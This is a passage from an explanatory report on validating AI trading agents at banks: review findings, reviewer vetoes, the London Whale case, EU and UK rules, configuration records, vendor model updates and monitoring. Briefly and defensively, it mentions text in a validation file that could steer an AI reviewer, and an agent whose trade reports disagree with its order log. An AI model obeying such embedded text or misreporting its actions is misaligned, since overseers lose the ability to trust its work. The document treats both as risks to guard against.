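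| Finding | Grade | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The deflated Sharpe ratio is 68%, below the 95% mark | High | A new dated version of the purpose statement and fresh test data |
| The agent reads a share split as a loss and sells the fund | Medium | Prices and holdings adjusted for splits, and a pass on new cases |
| The register omits 12 variants | Medium | The missing entries, and an explanation of how the desk missed them |
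| The file lists the wrong version of a software package | Low | A corrected list |

The bank should define each grade of finding by its consequences before the review begins. Otherwise the desk and the reviewer will bargain over grades, and a high finding can become a medium one in return for a promise to look into it. The reviewer may have good reasons to change a grade after hearing the desk's reply. The file should keep her first draft and those reasons so that a later reader can judge whether she changed the grade because the desk convinced her or because it kept pressing her.

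In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC asked for the reviewer's report to include a clear summary, the model's purpose, the results, the major limitations and the key assumptions. The reviewer should also list what she did not test. For the example agent, she would conclude that the file describes the agent accurately apart from the listed errors, that the registered results can be reproduced from the stored replies, and that the agent missed its performance mark. She would therefore not support deployment. Her opinion protects the bank only if she has the power to block the launch.

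### AI agents as reviewers

Much of this work is repetitive, so a bank may want to give it to another AI agent. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, warns that comparing agent-assisted reviews with manual ones overstates the agent's benefit, because the comparison also counts gains from digital records and ordinary automated tests. The remedy is to build the automated workflow without AI first, and then credit the agent with detecting a fault only if that workflow misses it.

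The demonstration uses six invented versions of a credit-scoring model with five planted faults. Automated tests find three of them. In one of the other two, a developer claims in a note that the forecasts are acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected. Five scripts, each imitating a type of reviewer, then examine the same records.

| Scripted reviewer | Faults found, of 5 | Found beyond the automated tests, of 2 | Other errors |
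|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct answers | 5 | 2 | None |
| Repeats the automated tests' results | 3 | 0 | None |
| Asks for more evidence everywhere | 3 | 0 | 12 unnecessary requests |
| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 | 0 | 9 false alarms on 14 harmless differences |
| Believes the developer | 3 | 0 | Accepts all 3 false claims |

The last four each detected 60% of the faults, but none of them found any that the automated tests had missed.

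Ahmadi Achachlouei tested no real AI agent, so the study can't show whether agents help. An earlier version of the study's software passed all 41 of its checks while containing five defects that made the evaluation misleading, which shows how easily a bank could mislead itself. AI-assisted reviews led by the author later found the defects, which is a small piece of anecdotal evidence for AI assistance.

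An agent could also save time on faults the tests have already found, for example by explaining their cause. In the study's illustrative calculation, a tool costs $100,000 plus $100 per review, and staff time costs $150 an hour. To break even, the tool would have to save 67 hours per review at a bank that does ten reviews, or 14 hours at one that does fifty. Any time people spend checking the agent's work reduces the saving.

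Under the proposed design, agents may draft findings and suggest tests but may not set a grade or approve a model. The design also treats everything the developer wrote as evidence, not instructions, because a validation file could contain text that steers an AI reviewer, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose.

Another problem is that a reviewing agent may miss the same faults as the developers' checks if it runs on the same language model as the agent under review, or as the coding agent that helped to build it. If the checks and the reviewing agent each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both, but the review catches nothing new and the full 20% get through if both miss the same faults.

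Many databases lower old prices whenever a fund pays a dividend, so a price listed for 2021 can depend on dividends paid in 2024. A coding agent might mistake these for the prices that investors saw at the time, and a reviewing agent built on the same model might make the same mistake when reading the code. Conventional software has a similar weakness. Ahmadi Achachlouei notes that the study's two separate versions of the scoring formula share an author and a specification, so both could contain the same error.

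Nobody seems to have measured how large this overlap is for agents that review other agents. A bank could estimate it for its own pair of agents by planting 100 faults. If each agent misses 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, both would miss about four of the same faults. If both miss 15 of the same faults, the reviewing agent catches only five of the 20 that got past the first check. Choosing a model from another vendor may help, but models trained on much of the same public text could still share some blind spots. The human reviewer should therefore spend her time on the steps where both agents rely on the same reading of the data, and check at least a few prices by hand against a source that neither agent used.

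## The reviewer's power to refuse deployment

The reviewer does not support deploying the example agent. Whether it starts trading anyway depends on who makes the final decision, and banks can assign that authority in several ways.

### Who has the last word

Under the weakest arrangement, the reviewer only gives advice. The head of the desk reads her report and decides whether to deploy the agent, and the file needs to contain only the report. This works if the desk takes advice well, but such a desk is the least likely to need a reviewer's protection.

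Requiring the desk to answer objections gives the reviewer somewhat more power. The head of the desk still decides, but must first reply in writing to each objection. The bank should require each reply either to accept the objection and give a date for the repair, or to dispute it with evidence. Otherwise the desk can write only "noted" in reply to an objection about a deflated Sharpe ratio of 68%. Even a weak reply leaves a record that an examiner or a court can read later, and that prospect may restrain the desk more than the reviewer's arguments do.

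With an overridable veto, the agent cannot start without the reviewer's approval unless a named senior executive overrules her. If that happens, the file records the refusal, the override and the reasons for both. The arrangement fails if executives overrule her routinely, say nine times out of ten, because her role is then only advisory.

The strongest veto is one that only the board can lift. The directors receive papers from both sides and vote, and the minutes go into the file. But boards meet only a few times a year, and few directors can judge a backtest, so they may rely on management's summary. A reviewer who knows that a refusal will take up the board's time may hesitate to refuse over anything but the most serious problems. The desk also has more reason to call its agent an "execution tool" and claim that it needs no review.

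The choice depends partly on what each person stands to gain or lose. Suppose a sound agent would earn the bank $500,000 and a seriously faulty one would lose it $5 million. On average, launching pays if:

chance of a serious fault < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

The bank's limit is about 9%. The head of the desk shares in the profits but may feel only a tenth of a loss. The reviewer may get all the blame for a loss but only a tenth of the credit for a gain.

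| Who decides | Gain that counts | Loss that counts | Highest acceptable chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who weighs both as the bank does | $500,000 | $5 million | 9% |
| Head of the desk | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50% |
| Reviewer | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |

These weights are invented, but the desk and the reviewer probably lean this way. With a 30% chance of a serious fault, the desk would launch an agent that the bank should reject, and with a 5% chance, the reviewer would refuse one that the bank should accept.

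An overridable veto is the best choice for most agents, including the example, because it sends disputed cases to someone who answers for both profits and losses. The bank should reserve the board's veto for agents that could do severe, irreversible harm, such as one that sends large wire transfers.

### The outcomes of a review

A reviewer who can only approve or refuse deployment will probably approve too often, because refusal seems excessive for a fault the desk could fix in a week. She therefore needs two outcomes in between.

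Approval with conditions suits faults with a known repair. The desk should meet the conditions before launch wherever possible, since it has less reason to hurry once the agent is making money. Each extra condition also lowers the chance that the desk will meet them all on time. If it has a 90% chance of meeting each of ten independent conditions on time, it has only a 35% chance of meeting all ten.

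Each condition of approval should have a deadline and a consequence that takes effect automatically. For example, the order system could stop accepting the agent's orders on 1 March if the desk has not supplied corrected price data by then. However, conditions cannot make up for missing evidence. A reviewer who writes "approved, provided that the agent proves profitable" has approved the agent without evidence of profit.

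A limited pilot suits questions that the reviewer can answer only by running the agent live, such as how orders fill. She sets the question, the largest amount at risk and the end date, after which the agent stops unless she makes a new decision. If the desk could extend the pilot every three months on its own, it could keep the agent deployed without her approval.

A reviewer who refuses deployment should give her reasons and say what evidence would change her mind. She should also refuse if the file is incomplete. Some approval systems treat silence after a fixed period as consent, which would reward a desk for sending a file that takes too long to understand.

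### JPMorgan's risk model in 2012

A bank can weaken its reviewers without overruling them. In early 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The case became known as the "London Whale", after the nickname of a London trader who took very large positions.

One limit on the portfolio used value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on, say, 95 days out of 100. Because the estimate comes from a model, changing the model can bring a portfolio back under its limit without selling any positions.

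The office wanted to use a new VaR model, which needed approval from the bank's Model Review Group. The bank temporarily raised the VaR limit because it expected that approval, according to JPMorgan Chase's slides, *CIO Task Force Update* (13 July 2012). The group then approved the model.

Such a temporary increase makes most sense if people expect the new model to report less risk. It also makes it harder for the reviewer to refuse the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit is $100 million, VaR is $110 million under the old model, and the desk expects $70 million under the new one. The bank raises the limit to $120 million until the review ends.

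If the reviewers approve the model, the traders are $30 million below their normal limit. If they refuse, the traders have to sell positions, perhaps at a loss, and the executives who raised the limit have to explain why they did. The reviewers would feel pressure to approve even if nobody mentioned these consequences to them.

On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed that the portfolio had lost about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter. In its quarterly report, filed at the same time, the bank described its disclosure controls as effective. In a 2013 order, the US securities regulator, the SEC, put the eventual loss at nearly $6 billion and described an internal control function as ineffective.

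In its July slides, JPMorgan Chase said the office had shown poor judgment, execution and escalation in the first quarter, and acknowledged that scrutiny had not kept pace with the office's activities. ABF Journal (2013) reports that when the bank released the results of two internal reviews in January 2013, it said its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, bore ultimate responsibility. The bank's task force thought Dimon could have done more to test what his staff told him.

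It is hard to say how much of the loss a refusal would have prevented, because the traders chose the positions and a different VaR figure would not have improved them. But if the group had refused the model, the bank would have had to judge the portfolio by the old one and either reduce the risk or openly defend a higher limit. Either course might have drawn senior managers' attention to the portfolio sooner.

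The example bank should not make commitments that depend on approval until the review ends. If it signs a two-year contract with the vendor and reassigns the portfolio manager before then, a refusal would leave it with a contract it can't use and nobody to rebalance $50 million.

### Making a refusal hold

The bank can enforce a refusal through the order system, which would accept the agent's orders only if they come with a valid release credential:

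1. When the reviewer approves an agent, software computes a hash of its configuration record.
2. She signs the hash with a digital key that only she and her deputy can use, and sets an end date.
3. Each day, the order system computes the hash of the configuration that is about to run and compares it with the signed one.
4. If the hashes differ, the signature is missing or the end date has passed, the system rejects every order from the agent.

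A developer who changes one sentence of the prompt then needs a new signature. An administrator could still switch the check off, so the reviewer should receive an automatic alert when anyone changes it. The check would also miss a change the vendor made to the language model without changing its version identifier, because the hash would stay the same.

The desk could also run a refused agent unofficially while the manager enters its orders under his own name. The vendor's bills might reveal this, since a manager who rebalances by hand once a month has no reason to run the agent every trading day.

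The reviewer also needs access to all the evidence, including raw logs and dropped variants, without asking the desk for each item. If she had to ask, the developers would learn what she suspects and could delay their answers. Direct read access to the logging server avoids both problems.

A desk can shorten the review, without openly refusing the reviewer time, by delivering the file late. Suppose the review takes 30 working days and the desk delivers the file 15 working days before launch instead of the promised 35. If the launch date stays fixed, the reviewer must skip about half the work. The bank should count the review period from the day the file is complete and move the launch date if necessary.

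The directors may hear only one side of a dispute if the executive who overruled the reviewer is the only one who reports to them. The reviewer should be able to send her report directly to the chair of the board's risk committee. Regular meetings between the two also help, because an unusual request for a meeting would reveal a disagreement before she had decided whether to pursue it.

Even if the desk has no say in the reviewer's pay, management can punish her by reorganising her team or transferring her a year after she refuses a deployment. The bank could require the risk committee's consent before anyone dismisses or transfers the head of review or cuts her pay. Junior reviewers would still depend on their boss to protect them.

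An executive who overrides the reviewer's refusal should have to name the finding whose risk he accepts, explain why the bank cannot wait, set extra limits and choose an end date no more than 90 days away. The agent's credential expires automatically on that date, so nobody has to argue for stopping an agent that is making money. Only the board should be able to renew the override. The reviewer's refusal stays in the file unchanged.

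The board should look at all current overrides of refusals together. For conventional models, the Federal Reserve recommends assessing risk in aggregate because several models may rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. If a bank has overridden refusals for five agents that run on the same language model, one fault in that model could affect all five.

Internal auditors can check whether every agent with live access has either an approval or a current override. This fits the role the Federal Reserve describes for them, which is to evaluate whether the bank's practices are effective and whether staff follow its policies, generally without repeating the validation.

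### Launching before the review is finished

A desk that expects a refusal may ask to launch before the validation is finished. SR 26-2 has an exception for urgent business needs, but it does not define urgency or set a deadline for finishing the validation, so the bank has to do both.

Some deployment requests are urgent. Suppose criminals find a new way to empty customers' accounts and steal $200,000 a day, and the bank has a partly tested agent that blocks such payments. The desk estimates that the agent would also block 500 genuine payments a day at a cost of $40 each, or $20,000 a day in total. Even if it stopped only a quarter of the thefts and blocked twice as many genuine payments as expected, it would prevent $50,000 in thefts a day and cost $40,000. A launch with daily checks and a two-week limit would be reasonable.

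The example desk has no such emergency. If the reviewer refuses deployment, the manager can keep rebalancing the portfolio monthly, and the bank gives up only an advantage the desk has not been able to prove.

The exception is also meant for a review that is still in progress. Launching an agent after the reviewer has refused it is an override, and the desk should not be able to call it early use. The bank's policy needs to make this explicit. Otherwise desks will claim an urgent need shortly before the reviewer's report is due.

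In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve wants reviewers to have enough influence "to effect any change", but it leaves each bank to decide whether they can stop a deployment. The guidance excludes agents, so a bank that wants its reviewers to be able to veto an agent's deployment has to write that power into its own policy.

### EU rules on authorising a trading algorithm

In the EU, the binding *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016) requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must also record the date and nature of every material software change, who made it and who approved it. These duties add to the general conditions that investment firms must meet, according to an explanatory text (European Commission, 2016). The UK's version of the rules appears in the FCA's *Resilience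 of Trading Systems* (2017).

The regulation does not give an independent reviewer a veto, and its article on deployment does not require the designated person to be independent of the desk. Firms must separate trading desks from risk control and compliance, but the stated aim is to stop anyone from concealing unauthorised trading. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge those responsible for algorithms when trading causes disorderly markets or raises suspicions of market abuse. A reviewer could not rely on that authority to object to a deflated Sharpe ratio of 68%.

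The testing standard is stricter, requiring the firm's methods to ensure that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working effectively in stressed markets. That standard is hard to meet with a language-model agent, because no number of successful test runs can rule out an unintended order. A firm would probably have to argue that separate software stops such orders before they reach the market.

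The Commission exempts an algorithm from the testing rules only if it is limited to making investment decisions and people carry out the orders by non-automated means. A desk whose software sent orders automatically could not use this exemption, even if a manager approved each order first.

After launch, the firm must validate its algorithms, strategies and approval arrangements every year. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit (if the firm has one) audits it and senior management approves it. The firm must then remedy any deficiencies listed in the report, so the risk function has more power in the annual validation than it has at launch.

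The yearly review includes a stress test at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months. That is sensible for a program that sends thousands of orders a minute. If the example agent's busiest day had 12 orders, handling 24 would reveal little about its judgment.

An EU or UK investment firm that ran an agent like the example would need to meet these rules and could also give the reviewer a veto. The simplest way to do this would be to make the reviewer the person who authorises deployment.

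### Personal responsibility in the UK

Under the UK's senior managers regime, each senior manager is responsible for a defined part of the firm. Regulators can take action against the manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. According to the National Law Review, the FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice for AI include senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce the risks in their area and seeking expertise where they need it.

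A written refusal makes it harder for a manager to claim later that he did not know about a problem. He can still override it, but he will want a reason that would satisfy a regulator. He might also prefer the reviewer to raise serious objections in conversation and leave them out of the report. The bank can discourage this by requiring the reviewer to file her draft before she discusses it with anyone outside the review team.

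The FCA found that staff at the firms that had deployed AI tools before settling their governance had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions when risks emerged. Adding governance later left gaps in accountability.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA found that firms using AI responsibly had generally defined when a person must step in and when staff must escalate a problem. Their senior managers also oversaw and challenged how AI risks were handled. The FCA did not prescribe a single governance model, so firms can still choose whether a reviewer may only advise, is owed an answer to objections, or can veto deployment.

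### The case against a veto

A reasonable objection to a veto is that it delays useful systems. Suppose the example agent would earn $500,000 a year if it were as good as the desk believes. A three-month delay would then cost $125,000, or $37,500 on average if the desk has a 30% chance of being right. The review would be worth this delay if it lowered the chance of a $5 million loss by at least 0.75 percentage points. Delay can cost far more for an agent that blocks fraud, so there is reason to review it first and keep the override available.

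Much of the delay is avoidable. The example reviewer agreed to the pass marks in January, so she and the desk do not have to negotiate them in December. A bank also does not need to give the reviewer a veto over every tool. For an agent that only summarises fund documents for staff, the power to give advice or to require an answer to objections may be enough.

Another objection is that a veto makes it unclear who is responsible when the agent fails, because the head of the desk can point to the reviewer's signature. The bank can reduce this problem by stating what each signature means. The reviewer certifies that the evidence supports the permitted use, while the desk remains responsible for the agent's conduct and results. An executive who overrides a refusal is responsible for that decision.

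Review is harder to separate from development if the reviewer tells the desk how to fix a fault, because she would then be judging her own idea. To avoid this, she can describe the fault and leave the repair to the desk, or a colleague can review the repair.

The most serious objection to the veto is that it rewards the reviewer for being too cautious. If she approves an agent, any losses it makes are visible, whereas the profits a refused agent would have made are not. In the earlier calculation, she sets a limit of 1% where the bank would accept 9%, which suggests how far this could distort her judgment.

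A bank can measure how often reviewers wrongly refuse sound agents by giving them old files of agents that later ran without serious faults, mixed with files of faulty agents. If the reviewers refuse 4 of 20 sound agents, the estimated rate of wrong refusals is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 44%. This estimate is imprecise but would distinguish slight caution from a habit of refusing almost everything. The reviewers should not know which files are old, and the bank should avoid files they have seen before.

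The bank can also require every refusal to include an estimate of what refusing will cost. The reviewer may still recommend against launch, but an executive considering an override can then weigh that cost against her objections. The bank should judge her advice by whether the agents that executives launched against it broke their limits, rather than by those agents' profits, because a year of good returns may be luck.

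### The decision on the example agent

The example agent's deflated Sharpe ratio is 68%, and the desk agreed in January not to deploy any agent below 95%. The reviewer therefore refuses the agent as proposed.

The desk asks the deputy chief executive, who can override refusals at this bank, to let the agent run. The desk argues that $50 million is a small sum for the bank, that the order limits contain the damage and that the agent made money in the holdout period. He declines to override the refusal. The desk's arguments are fair reasons to expect that the agent won't cause a disaster, but they don't show that it is better than the drift rule, which costs much less to run, and the launch is not urgent.

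The desk then asks for approval with conditions. The reviewer could accept this for the share-split fault, which has a clear repair, but no condition can supply the missing evidence of skill. She agrees to a pilot because small trades can test other things, such as whether the agent follows its limits and reports its trades accurately.

The bank draws on the EU regulation for its pilot limits. The regulation requires firms, before they deploy an algorithm, to set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of trading venues. The European Commission also calls for cautious limits and closer monitoring when a firm introduces an algorithm.

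| Item | Entry in the decision record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused as proposed, 18 December 2026 |
| Reason | Deflated Sharpe ratio of 68%, against a mark of 95% |
| Override | Requested by the desk and declined, because monthly rebalancing can continue |
| Limited pilot | 63 trading days, to test conduct, order execution and reporting |
| Required before the pilot | Correct handling of share splits, the 12 missing register entries, an accurate software list and a new breach test on 300 different days |
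| Size | $500,000 in the same 12 funds, with no more than $100,000 in any one fund |
| Orders | At most 12 a day, each up to $10,000 and within 1% of the latest market price, with a daily total of $50,000 |
| Venue and supervision | One trading venue, and the manager's approval for every order |
| Events that end the pilot | A forbidden order reaches the market, or the agent's report disagrees with the order log |
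| Required to reconsider the refusal | A new dated purpose statement and fresh test data |

The new breach test is needed because the fix for share splits changes the agent's inputs, and the earlier clean runs used the old configuration.

The desk should leave profit out of its case for a larger launch, because an agent that really beat the drift rule by four percentage points a year would trail it after 63 trading days about 38% of the time. If the pilot goes well, the desk can ask for a larger one, but the reviewer's refusal of the $50 million launch still stands.

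In the meantime, the desk could propose the drift rule, which would need a validation file too, though a much shorter one.

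## What an approval covers and when it ends

The reviewer has agreed to a pilot of the example agent, provided the desk first repairs the faults she listed. Her approval covers only the configuration record, which lists the exact language model, prompt, tools and limits the desk tested. If the vendor replaces the model in February, the agent will keep its name and its place in the bank's inventory, but the test results will describe a system that no longer runs.

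### The configuration record, field by field

| Field | Entry for the pilot | Why the record includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Vendor and exact dated version | The model makes every trading decision |
| Prompt | Full text with its hash, and any saved notes the agent starts from | One added sentence led variant 143 to exceed its daily limit on 37 days |
| Settings | Temperature (how much chance enters the choice of words), maximum reply length, and any setting the vendor controls | A high temperature makes replies vary more, and a short maximum length can cut off a list of orders |
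| Tools | Name, version and permissions of each program the agent can call | Tools determine what the agent can read and do |
| Data | Price and news suppliers, delivery times, adjustment for share splits | The agent used to read a split as a loss |
| Surrounding software | Code and package versions, the rule for turning replies into orders, the number of retries | A retry after a lost confirmation can double a purchase |
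| Limits | 12 funds, $10,000 an order, $50,000 a day, manager's approval | They cap the damage from a bad decision |
| Other systems | Any agent or model whose output the agent uses | A change there reaches the agent through its inputs |

Software should read these entries from the running system, because a developer who fills in a form may describe the version they meant to install. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose keeping much of this information in version-controlled files. Their software would scan the files after every change and on a regular schedule, and an agent could run only while the inventory listed it as validated.

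Prices and news change every day, so the record can specify only their source and format. The daily log has to store the actual prices and news, or nobody will be able to reconstruct why the agent sold bonds on a particular morning.

### Can a bank rerun an old decision?

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) uses the term "Verifiability Gap" for the shortfall between the evidence a delegated decision requires and the evidence a firm can still produce. The preprint's four studies cover different ways the gap can arise.

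In the simplest study, which uses no language model, Han fitted a standard credit-scoring formula to home-equity loan data, then refitted it with a third more records without changing the code or cutoffs. The two versions were equally accurate overall on 1,937 applications used in neither fit, but 23 decisions changed. One applicant's risk score fell from 0.558 to 0.549, below the 0.55 cutoff, which changed a denial to a referral. A bank that kept only the new version could not reproduce the denial, and any explanation it generated would be for a different decision.

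Because the old version was still available, Han could change one fact about the applicant at a time and confirm that the stated reasons had caused the denial.

Another study tested four dated releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, spread over 185 days, on 32 invented cases in lending, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio rebalancing. The second release made the same decisions as the first. Agreement then fell to 29 of the 32 cases (90.6%), and every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The third and fourth releases changed decisions in different cases, so a bank could not have told from the overall agreement rate which past decisions to re-examine.

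With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of changed decisions runs from about 2% to 25%. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the changes, because Claude Opus 5 gave its usual decision in 959 of 960 runs in a related test. The newer decisions may have been better, but for an approval it matters more that they differ from the ones the reviewer tested.

The arrangement of agents matters as well. Han compared a single agent with a chain of ten that passed reports to one another, both built on the same small model. Each arrangement made the same decisions every time it was run, but the two agreed on only 16 of 32 cases. A record that listed the model but not the arrangement would not have distinguished them.

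Han concludes that firms should keep evidence they can rerun, including tool outputs, settings, messages between agents and, where possible, the model itself. They should also renew an agent's authority whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially, rather than relying only on scheduled reviews.

For the example desk, stored replies are mostly sufficient as proof of what an agent did, since no customer is owed a reason for a fund trade. A lender needs more, because stored replies can't show whether a higher income would have changed a refusal. The studies don't measure how often auditors need to rerun a decision, and the experiments on chains of agents used mainly small models.

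### Which changes reopen the approval

The review takes 30 working days, so the bank can't repeat all of it after every edit. But if developers decide which changes are minor, they will probably classify most of them as minor. Before the pilot starts, the desk and the reviewer should agree on classes of change based on whether a change could alter the agent's orders and whether it could make a bad order more harmful.

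| Change | Class | What the desk must do |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the manager's screen | No review | Log it |
| Upgrade of a software package | No review if stored replies still produce identical orders | Replay the replies and have the reviewer sign the new hash |
| Reworded prompt | Partial retest | Register a new variant, rerun 20 stored days and repeat the breach test |
| New tool that reads more prices from the approved supplier | Partial retest | Repeat the tests for missing data and failed tools |
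| New tool that reads web pages or sends messages | New approval | Revise the permitted use and test with hostile text |
| Vendor's model update | New approval | Repeat the behaviour tests and the backtest, then run a new pilot |
| Higher order cap | New approval | Repeat the cost, stress and limit tests |
| New market | New approval | Write a new purpose statement and test on that market's data |

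Nobody can reliably tell by reading a reworded prompt whether it needs a new approval, since the sentence that spoiled variant 143 looked harmless. The desk can instead run the approved prompt twice on the same stored days, measure how much the two sets of portfolios differ, and then run the new prompt on those days. If the new prompt's portfolios differ from the approved prompt's by clearly more than the two approved runs differ from each other, the change needs a new approval.

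Raising the order cap changes the agent's authority. Steptoe notes in its analysis of the OCC's framework that such a change can materially alter an agent's risk even if nobody touches the model. If the desk doubles the cap, the agent can place an order twice as large. Under the square-root rule for market impact that Gencay used, that order costs 41% more per dollar traded, so its total impact cost is 2.8 times as high. The reviewer can still reuse evidence that the cap doesn't affect, such as how the agent handles a missing price.

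Small changes can also add up. If the partial retest tolerates a shift of two percentage points in bond holdings, ten rewordings could each pass with a one-point shift in the same direction, moving holdings by ten points in total. The desk should compare each new version with the configuration the reviewer last approved in full, rather than the previous edit.

The June draft of RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) proposed a similar procedure. Firms would write an impact assessment before making any change, log versions and approvals, and define when a change requires new validation and approval. The final guidance leaves more of this detail to each firm.

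### Changes that never reach the reviewer

Sorting changes into classes is useless if the system in production differs from the one on record, which can happen by accident or on purpose. In 2012 a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, led to unintended trades. In 2025 the SEC brought a case against the investment manager Two Sigma over unauthorised changes to its trading models.

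A fully approved release can still go wrong, for example when an engineer updates three of four servers and leaves old code running on the fourth. To catch this, the bank should calculate the hash from the files on every machine that can send orders. A hash of the intended release would match the record even if the fourth server were still trading on the old code.

Preventing unauthorised changes requires limits on access. A developer who can edit a live value, such as the share of the portfolio the agent may move in a day, can change the agent's trades without touching the code or the prompt. Values like this belong in the configuration record, and the person who proposes a change should not be able to put it into production. The bank can test both controls by having an engineer install an old file on one machine and alter a value on another, then timing how long the order system takes to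 reject the agent's orders.

### Checking a model that the vendor controls

The example bank can't see the model's training data or inner workings, any instructions the vendor adds to the prompt, or any change to the software that serves the model. It has to rely on the substitute checks that the RBI accepts, which Kumari lists as benchmarks, backtests, and tests of whether outputs are stable and robust.

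A benchmark is a set of cases with answers the bank fixed beforehand. In one case, the example agent might receive 11 of 12 prices and pass only if it leaves the twelfth fund alone. The bank can also repeat the cases every day to look for silent changes, but it needs enough cases to detect them. If an update altered 9.4% of decisions, as in Han's test, the bank would miss it 37% of the time with ten independent cases and less than 1% of the time with fifty. That calculation assumes answers are otherwise stable, so the example desk would have to run each case several times.

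The vendor should not train later models on the benchmark cases, or good results on them will no longer be reliable evidence of performance. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists restrictions on model training among the terms a bank could add to its contract, mainly to protect customer data, and the same clause would also protect the benchmark.

Backtests work on a sealed model too, subject to the earlier caution about models that remember the test period.

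Stable outputs can also mislead when a model gives every case the same answer. In one of Han's tests, a small model with its temperature set to zero assessed 32 real credit applications. It produced identical records every time, so it scored perfectly for stability, but it approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the older credit formula had refused. A stability check should therefore include cases that call for different answers. To test robustness, the bank can reorder the news items or round the prices slightly and see whether the trades change more than they should.

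Under the final RBI guidance, a firm that relies on a vendor's model "remains accountable for its outcomes", as quoted by Mint. If the vendor discloses too little, the firm must identify and reduce the resulting risks. The June draft gave limiting the model's use as one example. The example bank could keep the order cap low until it had more evidence of its own, which seems wiser than relying on the vendor's assurances.

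### Notice, fixed versions and local models

| Arrangement | What the bank gets | Can it rerun old decisions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of updates | Time to prepare for a change | Only while the old version remains available | The vendor may define "update" narrowly |
| Fixed version | The same named model until a stated date | Approximately, until that date | The vendor can still change how it serves the model |
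| Locally run model | A copy the bank can keep | Yes, if it also preserves the software and settings | The bank must pay for and maintain the system |

Notice of an update is the cheapest arrangement, but a 30-day notice period would end before the review did. A review of 30 working days followed by a pilot of 63 trading days takes more than four months, and the agent has to stop during that time unless the old version remains available throughout. The contract should also define an update to include changes to hidden instructions and to the settings a customer may use. For example, Han reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that set the temperature. A firm that relied on a temperature of zero would therefore lose part of its ability to repeat old runs.

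The bank can schedule the next review if the version is fixed, but a fixed version can still vary in its decisions. Han found that a dated release of Claude Haiku, run on the vendor's servers at zero temperature, departed from its usual decision in 1 of 320 runs, while a small model on a local machine never did. A difference of one run is too small to show that local models are more reliable, and Han presents the result only as proof that a fixed version does not guarantee identical results.

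A local model gives the bank the most control over its evidence, but the bank also has to handle hardware, security and maintenance. The best models may not be available to run locally. For the example agent, a fixed version with six months' notice of its retirement is probably enough. The case for a local model is stronger for a lending agent, because the bank may have to justify a refusal a year later.

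The bank also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the same vendor. Many lenders can come to rely on the same few systems. In Han's study of 24.4 million US mortgage applications in six states from 2019 to 2023, two systems made between 78% and 90% of the automated credit assessments each year. The data don't show that an update ever disrupted many lenders at once, but a bank whose main agent and fallback share a model could lose both on the same day.

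### What to watch after launch

Even an unchanged agent can meet conditions that nobody tested, which is another reason for the OCC's doubts about one-time validation. The desk therefore has to keep collecting evidence while the agent trades.

Profit reveals a change in performance too slowly to be the main signal. Reliably detecting that a true Sharpe ratio of 1.6 had fallen to zero would take nearly two and a half years, by the earlier record-length arithmetic. A loss limit is still sensible as a last resort, since a large loss needs attention whatever caused it.

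Attempts to break a limit are quicker to interpret. If the agent tries to break a limit on 1% of days, the chance of three or more such days in a 63-day pilot is about 2.5%. If it tries on 5% of days, the chance is 62%. Attempts on three days are therefore good grounds for stopping the pilot, even if the software blocked them all.

The desk can check for drift in the agent's actions by rerunning the same 20 stored days every week and comparing the portfolios with those from the approved configuration. Live trades are harder to compare because the agent may be trading differently only in response to a changed market. The weekly rerun rules out that explanation, but it can't reveal problems that arise only in new conditions.

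The threshold for drift has to allow for noise in small samples. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated a common method of setting such a threshold and found that it flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed. They eliminated the false alarms by setting the threshold with the same calculation and sample sizes as the live check. Even a well-set alarm with a 1% chance of a false alarm each week has a 41% chance of at least one in a year, so a single alarm should lead to an investigation rather than a suspension.

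Staff reversals are an ambiguous measure of the agent's performance. If the manager refuses 8% of the agent's orders in January and 1% in March, the agent may have improved, or the manager may have stopped reading them. During the pilot, the desk inserts clearly wrong proposals, which help to show whether the manager is still reading.

Near-misses are events that did no harm only because of luck or a final safeguard. Suppose the agent sends an order twice and the duplicate fails because the market has just closed. The portfolio is unaffected, but the fault is as serious as if the duplicate had gone through. In its June draft, the RBI proposed that firms periodically review near-misses, incidents and staff interventions. The desk should use software to log near-misses where it can, because people report fewer of their own if they expect blame.

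| Signal during the pilot | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt to break a limit | First day with an attempt | Third such day in the pilot |
| Forbidden order reaches the market | – | First occurrence, which ends the pilot |
| Agent's report disagrees with the order log | – | First occurrence, which ends the pilot |
| Weekly rerun of 20 stored days | A larger shift than in 99% of comparisons between runs of the approved configuration | The same result two weeks in a row |
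| Orders the manager refuses | More than 10% in a month | More than 25% in a month |
| Near-miss | Every one | Second with the same cause |
| Model version or configuration hash | – | Any difference from the signed record |
| Return compared with the drift rule | 5 percentage points behind | 10 percentage points behind |

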